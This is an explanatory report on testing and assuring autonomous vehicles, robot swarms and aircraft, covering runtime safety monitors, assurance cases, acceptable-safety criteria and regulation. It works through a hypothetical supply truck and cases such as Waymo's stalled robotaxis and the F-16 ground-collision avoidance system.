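Waymo told state officials in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. One city supervisor pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

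Each car did roughly what its designers intended, which was to request help when in doubt. Waymo had introduced this cautious rule when the fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. But the rule relied on staff answering promptly, and they did not when many cars requested help at once.

A fleet of supply trucks shows how sharply this can happen. Suppose 100 trucks share two remote operators, who each need 40 seconds per request and so can answer 180 requests an hour between them. Each truck normally asks for help about once an hour, which the operators can easily handle. Then the traffic lights fail, and each truck needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. Each truck now gets an answer only about every 33 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and stands still for the other 18, so at any moment about 55 of the 100 trucks are blocking the road.

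A test of one truck in the same power cut would show it waiting 40 seconds and driving on. Ten trucks would produce at most 40 requests an hour, and the wait would hardly change. The trouble starts at about 47 trucks, so a trial with the original ten would not reveal it, however long it lasted.

Stopped cars can also block each other, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in pictures of the power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

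Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That addresses one cause, but any citywide event can present hundreds of identical cars with the same problem in the same hour. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies. In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

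Almost none of this appears in the crash statistics, which include a collision with a stopped robotaxi but not a fire engine that arrives late because a robotaxi blocked its way.

### Testing a swarm

Robotaxis interfere with each other by accident, whereas a robot swarm depends on interaction. Each robot follows simple rules based on what it senses nearby, without a plan for the whole swarm. Useful behaviour, such as spreading out to search an area, emerges from many robots doing this at once.

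*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) adapts the AMLAS method to swarms. It keeps the six stages of AMLAS but builds the safety argument around the swarm's emergent behaviour instead of a trained model. Developers therefore write safety requirements for the swarm as a whole, and develop and verify its behaviour in the stages where they would train and verify a model under AMLAS.

*AERoS* uses the example of a public cloakroom where a swarm of robots stores and returns people's jackets. Each robot might have a rule to stop when a person is close, while the swarm as a whole might be required never to block the exit. Twenty robots can each follow their rule correctly and still block the exit together. Engineers cannot program the swarm requirement directly, because no single robot can detect that the group is blocking the exit. They have to change the individual rules, run the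 whole swarm again and check whether the exit stays clear.

Like AMLAS, the method organises the evidence but gives no criterion for how much is enough. Engineers must also decide how many robots a test needs, and the remote operators' backlog shows that test results can depend heavily on that number.

The same approach would suit the supply trucks, although they are not a swarm. Their developers could require that no more than five of the 100 trucks ever wait for an answer at once. The guidebook describes tests that connect real operators to simulated machines, so the developers could test this requirement without buying 100 trucks. For example, two operators could spend an evening answering requests from 100 simulated trucks while the traffic lights fail.

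## Monitoring safety limits while the system runs

However long the developers test the supply truck, it will eventually meet a situation that none of their tests included. They can prepare for this with a runtime monitor, a simpler onboard mechanism that watches the system and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit, early enough to prevent an accident. The monitors that Black and Koopman ran on their semi-autonomous vehicle only recorded violations.

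### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a long-established design for monitoring safety limits while a system runs. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and updating controllers while a machine was running. They now also use it around learned components.

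A complex controller performs the machine's task, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple safety controller, which engineers can verify, only keeps the machine out of danger. A decision module chooses which one is in control. In the truck, the planner is the complex controller, and the safety controller only has to brake hard until the truck stops. The decision module and the safety controller together form the monitor.

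The engineers must choose which property to monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such monitors, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. So the monitor must keep the machine in what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, from which the safety controller can stay within the limits from then on. The truck is in a recoverable state if its stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, is no longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle. This condition combines speed and distance, so limiters that check each command separately, like those on the XQ-58A, could not enforce it.

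The monitor has to trigger the fallback slightly before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 s, a truck at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m between checks. Engineers can work out the trigger condition in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and intervene when the simulation shows that the manoeuvre will soon be too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions worked out in advance take little computing, but are only as good as the mathematical description of the safe region they are based on, and can be too cautious. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go.

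Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitor. Some hand back control as soon as the trigger condition clears, while "latched" monitors wait for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval. Without a latch, control can switch back and forth near the limit, which wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride.

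Later designs change parts of this scheme. A filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one instead of switching controllers, so it intervenes more smoothly but needs more computing. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance by checking its output while the system runs. If a new fallback plan fails the check, the machine can still follow the last one that passed. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds assume-guarantee reasoning, so monitors enforce a contract for each component and the contracts together imply a rule for the whole system.

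The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or the decision module.

### The truck's monitor

Suppose the developers fit the truck with a laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the nearest object in its path. They also add an emergency brake that slows it at 7 m/s² on a dry road, compared with the 5 m/s² that the planner uses. The monitor needs no definition of a person, because it brakes for anything in the way. Its total delay, including the interval between checks, is 0.3 s. At 15 m/s, it must therefore act when an obstacle is

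(15 × 0.3) + 15²/(2 × 7) = 4.5 + 16.1 ≈ 20.6 m away

The monitor would have compensated for the delay in the planner that waits for three detections, without having to detect the cause. The truck with that planner reached a person at 7.7 m/s, but with the monitor, emergency braking begins 0.93 s after the person comes into view and the truck stops about 30 cm short of them.

On a wet road, the tyres can hold only 4 m/s², however strong the brake is. The monitor still waits until the obstacle is 20.6 m away, because nothing tells it that the road is wet. The truck covers 4.5 m before it starts to slow, and reaches the obstacle at

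√(15² − 2 × 4 × 16.1) ≈ 9.8 m/s

or 35 km/h. The monitor worked exactly as designed. An engineer may even have proved that it always stops the truck in time, but the proof would have assumed braking of 7 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues say that such guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

The developers could instead base the trigger on the worst case, braking of 4 m/s². The monitor would then have to act at 32.6 m, which is beyond the range of the truck's sensors. The truck would therefore have to slow to 14.3 m/s, even on dry roads, and its trip would take 837 seconds instead of 800.

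It can allow 37 seconds, but the early trigger also causes false alarms. At 14.3 m/s, the monitor has to brake as soon as anything appears 30 m ahead, before the planner can recognise a plastic bag and drive over it. The later trigger gives the planner 9.4 m of road, or about 0.6 s, to react first.

Even the later trigger can interrupt ordinary stops, because the formula assumes that the truck keeps its speed during the delay. Suppose the planner is braking at 5 m/s² and will stop just short of a person. When the truck has slowed to 10.5 m/s and has 11 m left, it is too close by the formula, so the monitor takes over even though the planner would have stopped the truck in time. The check has to account for braking already under way.

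The delay from a false alarm depends on how control returns to the autonomous system after the truck stops. If the truck stops from 15 m/s and then accelerates on its own at 1.5 m/s², it loses about 6 seconds. With 100 seconds to spare, it can make 16 such stops and still deliver the supplies on time. If a remote operator has to release it and takes 40 seconds to answer, the third false alarm makes the supplies late.

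A rain sensor could switch the monitor between two triggers. That would avoid most of these drawbacks, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

### Deriving a monitor's limits from hazards

The truck's monitor guards against one hazard that its developers had already listed. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) show how a team can derive a monitor's limits systematically. They applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft. The network learned the same way as the agents on the XQ-58A.

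The listed hazards include coming too close to another aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. Each becomes a safety goal and then a requirement on the monitor. For example, if the network's command would break the minimum separation, the monitor must correct it. Another hazard, an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, limits the corrections the monitor can make, because a sharp turn to avoid a collision could injure the pilot or overstress the aircraft.

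The design has three layers of protection. A filter keeps the aircraft away from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. A second monitor watches quantities such as speed and roll rate, and hands control to a safety pilot if they exceed the test limits. The pilot can also take over at any time. The filter has to avoid collisions without exceeding the second monitor's limits. It was still an open question how much room to leave between these two layers so that the second monitor does not keep ending the test.

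The analysis also found rules that the monitor would not enforce. The wingman should stay out of the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, and should stay where the safety pilot can see the lead. Hobbs and colleagues made these rules "soft" constraints because breaking them briefly may do no harm. The network learns to follow them, and the pilot decides whether to intervene. One resulting requirement is that the pilot must know the monitor does not protect against violations of these rules.

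The study leaves the numbers, including the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms, to later design work. The layers it describes are also not fully independent, because the network, both monitors and the pilot's displays all receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. The study lists the loss of GPS as a condition that could lead to several of the hazards, and requires both aircraft to check that the reported values are reasonable. However, a plausible but wrong position could pass that check and mislead all the automatic layers at once. The pilot can still check by looking out of the window, since the planned flights take place only by day in clear weather, but an operational version without a pilot would lack this safeguard.

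### What Safe-ROS proved

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a monitor built for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores, and proves some of the monitor's properties mathematically. The robot's navigation software runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs. The monitor is a separate program whose only rule is to stop the robot if anything is within 5 cm. A third program, the orchestrator, passes on the navigation software's speed commands but replaces them with zero while the monitor is requesting a stop.

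The team used a model checker to examine every possible execution of the monitor program and confirmed that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that it has stopped. They also used an automatic proof tool to confirm that a model of the orchestrator outputs zero speed whenever there is a stop request and otherwise passes on each command unchanged.

The original requirement was for the robot to stop immediately, but the model checker could not express time limits, so the proof covers only stopping eventually. The difference matters because at 0.5 m/s the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The proof also relies on the program's own record that the robot has stopped. The program makes this record right after it sends the stop signal, so the proof would hold even if the signal got lost and the wheels kept turning.

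Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover sensor errors, message delays or faulty motors, and that the architecture does not establish how the safety of the whole system arises from how the monitor and the navigation software interact. The design calls for separate hardware for the two, but in the prototype they share a laser scanner and a computer.

The team therefore also tested the robot. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into its way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software, and the monitor still intervened several times afterwards. These interventions are good evidence that the robot needed a monitor. The tests provide less evidence about how the robot handles obstacles that the shared scanner misses, such as a cable below its beam.

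Benjumea and colleagues also warn that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, because it may have stopped in a hazardous place. They would like a future version of the monitor to return the robot to the door, which a simple cut-off switch could not do. But that monitor would have to navigate, so it would be much harder to verify than one that only stops the robot.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

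The best flight experience with a runtime monitor comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which oversees human pilots and has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS levels the wings and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

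AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But the individual cases are persuasive, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. Popular Science reported two more cases from 2020, which the Air Force Safety Center confirmed. In both, the pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the rest of the recovery.

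Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial that the designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them with no protection.

The designers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have reacted by then. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives them less protection.

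Auto GCAS has several advantages over the truck's monitor. The ground does not move, a map of it exists in advance, and pulling up is nearly always safe. Even so, the designers had to list situations in which the system must not act, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre.

### Whether a monitor reduces the evidence needed

Simple arithmetic supports the Department of Defense guidebook's claim that a validated monitor reduces the evidence needed for the rest of the system, at least for a single hazard.

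Suppose the stakeholders accept one collision per million kilometres. The truck meets that limit if the monitor has to step in once per 10,000 km to prevent a collision and fails in one of every 100 such cases. By the 3/*r* rule, the team can support the first rate by driving 30,000 km without the monitor having to step in, which would take ten trucks 12.5 days. It can support the failure rate by staging 300 emergencies without a monitor failure, which would take six days at 50 a day. Without the monitor, the same trucks would need to drive for 3.4 years without a collision to support the overall limit.

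The saving recurs with every update because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when the complex controller changes. The truck's developers could retrain the perception program and repeat only the 12.5 days of driving. They would have to partition the monitor from the new software, as the guidebook recommends for all safety-critical software.

But multiplying the two rates assumes that the planner and the monitor fail independently. Suppose the rangefinder sits behind the same window as the camera, and mud on that window causes one in ten of the planner's failures. The monitor then fails in at least a tenth of the cases where the planner fails, and the truck has a collision about once per 100,000 km, ten times the limit. The testers would miss this in the staged emergencies if they cleaned the window every morning.

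In December 2023, an F-16 crashed in South Korea after a combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force Public Affairs' *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A monitor that relied on the same unit would have lost its information when the pilot most needed help. Auto GCAS is designed not to act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is sensible because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground, but it means some faults also remove the protection.

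The calculation also covers only the hazard that the monitor checks. If a flood has washed away a bridge, the rangefinder detects nothing in the truck's path, and the monitor lets the truck drive on. The team needs as much evidence about such hazards as it would without a monitor, and it won't look for evidence about a hazard that nobody has identified. The guidebook itself says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

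A fallback can also cause harm, as Cruise's pull-over rule did. Two fallbacks may conflict. For example, if an aircraft near the ground is about to collide with another, a monitor that checks only for other aircraft might command a dive. If each monitor has its own manoeuvre, some part of the system has to choose which one to use, and engineers have to verify that part as well.

The guidebook's claim therefore holds for a named hazard if the monitor has its own sensors and computer, and if the fallback is safe wherever the system operates. Auto GCAS nearly meets these conditions for flight into terrain, but it shares navigation data with the pilot. A robot that stops in an empty corridor may also meet them. The truck's developers need more evidence, because their monitor is a controller that can give unsafe commands. They should put it through the same hazard analysis as the planner, starting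 with emergency braking on a wet bend or a railway crossing.

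## Deciding whether the evidence justifies fielding

By the time the supply truck is ready, its developers have a hazard analysis, component goals, bench and track test results, and a monitor with its own tests. Different teams produced this evidence to answer different questions, but whether to field the truck (put it into real use outside the test team's control) is a single decision based on all of it.

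An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, argue that car makers can no longer justify releasing a vehicle just by collecting the documents from each stage of development. The requirements and tests will have gaps, so the maker has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

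### A fragment of the truck's argument

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The table below shows one branch of the truck's case.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The truck is safe enough to carry supplies from the depot to the outpost |
| Context | Software version 8, the 12 km road, speeds up to 15 m/s, visibility of at least 30 m, and at most one harmful event per million km |
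| Strategy | Take each hazard in turn |
| Claim about hazard H1 | The truck can always stop within the distance it sees |
| Component claims | Slowing starts within 0.5 s of the first detection, and the brakes then deliver 5 m/s² |
| Evidence | Stops from 15 m/s on the test track, all within 30 m |
| Counter-argument | The track was dry, and on a wet road the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² |

The evidence supports the component claims, which in turn support the claim about H1. That claim and similar branches for the other hazards together support the top claim. The argument applies only within its context, so the same track results would not support a claim about another road or version 9 of the software.

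A counter-argument, which specialists call a defeater, gives a reason why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is correct. The developers can answer this one by narrowing the context to dry roads or by changing the truck. If they limit its speed to 13.6 m/s, it can stop within 30 m on a wet road too:

(13.6 × 0.5) + 13.6²/(2 × 4) ≈ 6.8 + 23.1 ≈ 30 m

The trip then takes 882 seconds, which still meets the deadline of 900. But the truck has 18 seconds to spare instead of 100, enough to cover the delay from about 1 km of fog on a wet road. Resolving a question about brakes has weakened the claim that the supplies arrive on time, and the people at the outpost need to know that. A reviewer can follow this effect from one branch to another when everything is in one argument.

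### The York guidance, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a case for a whole machine. The University of York first issued the guidance in 2022 and revised its part on verification in July 2026. The guidance has eight stages, and in each one developers produce evidence and use it to fill in a template for part of the argument. Developers can apply York's AMLAS method to learned components.

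The developers first define the operating context, which covers what the machine does by itself, in which conditions, and which scenarios it will meet there. A description with too little detail can miss hazards. For example, a description of an office that lists only "walls" does not distinguish translucent walls, which a laser scanner may not detect. However, too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

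To find hazardous scenarios, the developers take each decision the machine makes and combine what is true, what the machine believes and what it could do. If a person is on the road and an autonomous truck believes the road is clear, carrying on leads to a collision. If the road is clear and the truck believes someone is there, a sudden stop may cause a collision from behind. The truck can also choose badly when its belief is correct. The final description of each scenario leaves out the belief, because the belief is a possible cause of the hazard.

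**3. Safe operating concept.** The developers first write requirements for behaviour that an outside observer could see, such as keeping enough distance from the vehicle ahead, and later write requirements for the brakes. They may also define a reduced set of operating conditions for use after a fault. For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors may drive slowly to a place where its passengers can get out.

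**4. Safety requirements.** The developers pass the requirements down from the system to its subsystems and components. At each level, they have to show that the lower requirements preserve the intent of the higher ones. Linking two requirements is not enough. The truck's three component limits add up to 0.5 s and are linked to its total limit, but none of them covers the planner's wait for three detections.

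**5. Design.** The developers justify their choice of backups, fault tolerance and runtime monitors. The backups need to differ from one another, because identical ones share the same weaknesses. Someone independent of the designers reviews the result, and for a high-risk system the reviewer may have to come from another organisation.

**6. Hazardous failures.** A design can meet every requirement and still behave dangerously in a way that no requirement covers. Analysts search for such behaviour by applying prompt words to each component's output. Traditional prompts include "less" and "part of", and the guidance suggests adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". For the truck, "intermittent" helps analysts identify the case where the perception program finds a person in one picture and misses them in the next.

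**7. Operation outside the context.** The machine has to recognise when it is leaving its operating conditions and have a plan for that case. A farm robot that can work in rain but not snow has to cope with sleet. Handing control to a person takes time. The guidance cites a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 15 m/s, the truck would travel 525 m in that time.

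**8. Verification.** The developers plan their tests and proofs, explain why these are sufficient, and keep a log of what they did. The tests should cover the requirements, the operating conditions, the scenarios and rare but dangerous events. The guidance advises treating mathematical proofs with caution and combining them with tests, because a proof applies to a model of the machine.

The stages form a loop, so a hazard found during design goes back to stage 2. But the guidance covers only the work before fielding, and only a single machine. It would not lead a team to anticipate the backlog that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, because the backlog depended on the number of cars.

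Some of the ready-made claims are also stronger than any evidence could support. One is that the developers have identified all hazardous scenarios, although Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. An independent review makes this claim more credible but doesn't prove it. The truck's developers could make a more modest claim, such as that the last 10,000 km of driving revealed no new kind of hazard. A reader can check that claim, and one new kind of hazard from that driving would refute it.

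### Recent work on structure

Loba and colleagues propose keeping several arguments separate, because arguments about different things are easily mixed up in a long document. For example, a certificate that the team followed a standard is evidence about the team, but little evidence that the truck stops within 30 m. The central argument is about risk, with one part on how the vehicle behaves and another on whether the organisation is capable of building it safely. Others cover compliance with laws, conformity with standards, and the background an outsider needs. A "soundness argument" explains how the team looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning.

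They derived this structure from earlier publications and their own experience with trucks. It seems sensible, but they have not tested whether reviewers find more errors with it.

The quality of a safety argument also depends on when the team writes it. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, develop the argument alongside the vehicle from the first concept onwards. Many car makers, in the authors' experience, write it at the end, and a team that gathers its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever evidence it has.

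One example is an automated truck that drives between logistics centres and must not operate in heavy snow. The general template includes claims that the truck measures its surroundings correctly and recognises when it has left its permitted conditions. Applying the template to this truck shows that it lacks a claim that this recognition triggers the manoeuvre that brings the truck to a safe stop, so every claim could be true even if the truck kept driving in heavy snow.

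The team keeps checking the argument after fielding. It attaches measurable indicators to claims, such as how often the truck fails to detect heavy snowfall. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the team looks for the cause. It may only need to correct an assumption or the threshold, or it may have to change the truck and the argument. If the template was at fault, the team corrects it for future projects.

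In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a further difficulty for systems built on large AI models: the supplier may update the model, and the system's owner has no control over this. If the truck relied on such a model to interpret its orders, its assurance case could become out of date overnight even though nobody at the depot had changed anything.

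### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer can find many weaknesses just by following the links. The table shows four entries from an invented record for the truck, which now runs version 8 of its software.

| Safety goal | Component goal | Latest test | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck never stops on a railway crossing | None | None | None recorded |
| It keeps braking for a person who leaves the picture | The planner remembers the person until the camera shows an empty spot | None | The camera's view recovers when the truck stops |
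| It stops within the distance it sees | The brakes reach 5 m/s² within 0.2 s | Passed with version 8 | The tyres are in good condition, but nobody inspects them |
| Slowing starts within 0.5 s of detection | The perception program reports a person within 0.2 s | Passed with version 7 | The processor is no busier than before |

Everyone agrees on the safety goal that the truck must not stop on the railway crossing, but no component has a corresponding goal and no team is responsible for preventing such a stop. The planner would need a map of the crossing, and the monitor's emergency brake would need a rule for it.

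The component goal for the planner's memory has no test. The code may be correct, but the case contains no evidence that it is.

The brake test is recent and valid, but it assumes the tyres have enough tread, which nobody monitors. Tyres wear down, so the truck could pass every test in spring and need more than 30 m to stop by autumn. The remedy is to make a named person responsible for inspecting the tyres at a fixed interval, and to set a tread depth at which the truck stays in the depot.

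The evidence for the perception program comes from an older software version. It may still hold, but someone would have to argue that the update could not have changed the program's speed. Repeating the test would be quicker here, because an update tends to invalidate the assumption about the processor.

A computer could run all these checks every night, but other checks need judgement. One is to trace a piece of evidence up to the claims that depend on it. If a dozen claims all rest on the same simulator, one mistake in it undermines all of them, however many documents the case contains. Another check is to ask why each component goal is enough for the safety goal above it, as stage 4 of the York guidance requires.

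### The objection from confirmation bias

Leveson objects to the whole safety-case approach because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it is not. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does. She also points out that there is little evidence that writing safety cases makes systems safer.

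For example, an engineer asked to show that the truck stops within 30 m will test it on a dry track, while one asked to find a condition in which it doesn't will wet the track first.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Leveson's side thinks safety cases encourage such failures, while defenders think this safety case was a bad one. Loba and colleagues cite the accident as an example of the bias that arises when evidence comes before argument, and as a reason to start the argument earlier.

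Defenders of safety cases can reply that independent reviewers can examine the argument, and that developers can record counter-arguments and answer them. Loba and colleagues include both measures in their soundness argument. Defenders can also say that abandoning safety cases would leave the bias in place but make it harder to spot, because the reasons for fielding would not be written down.

These replies show that a safety case can avoid the bias, but not that it usually does. A reviewer who is paid by the developer and arrives a week before launch has little reason to find a serious problem. A team can also write weak counter-arguments that it knows how to answer. If safety cases often go wrong under ordinary commercial pressure, not every failure is the fault of the people who used them.

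STPA, the kind of analysis Leveson prefers, could supply counter-arguments to the assurance case. If one team uses it to search for unsafe control actions and another has to answer each of them in the assurance case, the first team's job is to prove the second wrong. The decision-maker should also ask which counter-arguments remain unanswered. If there are none for a complicated machine in an open environment, that suggests the search was not thorough.

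### What counts as safe enough

Every assurance case needs a definition of acceptable safety, which the York guidance takes as an input. Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it is to agree on one. When the UK's Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

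The main argument for using the average as the standard is that if automated vehicles harm fewer people per kilometre than the drivers they replace, every month of delay leads to more deaths. The average is also a single number that anyone can understand.

Nobody has this number when it is needed because, as the 3/*r* rule showed, the truck's developers would have to drive for years to establish a low rate of harm. The number is also an average, so it does not show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers on some road injure ten people over a certain distance, eight in vehicles and two on foot. Automated trucks injure five over the same distance, all of them on foot. The trucks halve total injuries, but people on foot suffer two and a half times as many as before, even though they gain nothing from the trucks and nobody asked for their consent.

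Koopman treats acceptable safety as a set of constraints that must all hold, so good performance on one cannot compensate for breaking another. A vehicle should be at least as safe overall as a human driver. It should also not shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver, or repeat the same dangerous behaviour.

One broken constraint could keep a vehicle off the road even though the vehicle would save lives overall. The number of constraints can also grow. If evaluators compare the trucks with human drivers for 20 groups of people, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, about one group will appear worse off by chance even if the trucks are as safe as human drivers for every group. Evaluators therefore have to keep the groups and limits few and set them before the results come in.

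Loba and colleagues use both global criteria, which concern the vehicle's overall record, and scenario-based criteria, which concern the risk in particular situations. They leave open how to connect the two, for instance how much risk each scenario may contribute to the total.

Koopman's approach is better for a fielding decision. Developers can test many of his constraints in advance, and the average is already one of them. His approach also prevents engineers from trading risk between groups of people without telling anyone. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones who bear it. Those who impose constraints should still estimate the harm a delay would cause, because people are also at risk of being killed by human drivers in the meantime.

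### What the rules require

The US directive on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, concentrates on who decides. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most such weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and must go through realistic tests. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work. The directive does not prescribe how to organise the argument. It would not apply to the supply truck, which is unarmed.

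UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. According to Loba and colleagues, it does not provide a process for constructing one. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, and like the directive, it does not set an acceptable rate of harm.

Rules for approving road vehicles increasingly combine a safety argument with tests. Loba and colleagues report that a 2022 European Union regulation already requires a safety argument for type approval of automated vehicles. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that also requires a safety case, along with audits of the manufacturer's safety management, vehicle tests, and monitoring in service. The draft's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, the first of the Law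 Commission's three options.

China's GB 44721-2026 is a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, as the prefix "GB" indicates. The 2024 standard with the same number, GB/T 44721, was only a recommendation. A manufacturer therefore has less freedom under GB 44721-2026 than under UL 4600, which is voluntary.

California also requires developers to test over a minimum distance, first with a safety driver and then without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) for light vehicles and 500,000 miles (about 805,000 km) for heavy ones. Completing one phase without a harmful event would support only the claim that such events happen no more than once per 27,000 km for a light vehicle, or once per 268,000 km for a heavy one. Tests of this length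 can reveal problems, but they are too short to show that a vehicle is as safe as a good driver.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's freeway service depended on the claim that its cars would stay out of lanes closed for construction, but in 2026 they entered such lanes on two occasions.

The first contradiction came in spring. Waymo's recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

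The notice gives two causes for the May entries. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause is a conflict between goals, like the one that made the Cruise taxi pull over with a woman underneath it. Avoiding a hazard in the vehicle's own lane is usually right, but not if doing so takes the vehicle into a crew of road workers.

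Waymo had evidence in its favour. In May it stated that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May. The notice lists 13 entries in that period, or about one for every 29,000 trips through a zone.

This average leaves out the two most important facts, which are where and when the entries happened. All 13 were on freeways, but the figure of 10,000 does not separate freeways from city streets. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, presumably because one closure caused the same error in several cars. Such errors are not independent, so the next unusual closure could again cause an error in every car that reaches it.

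Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

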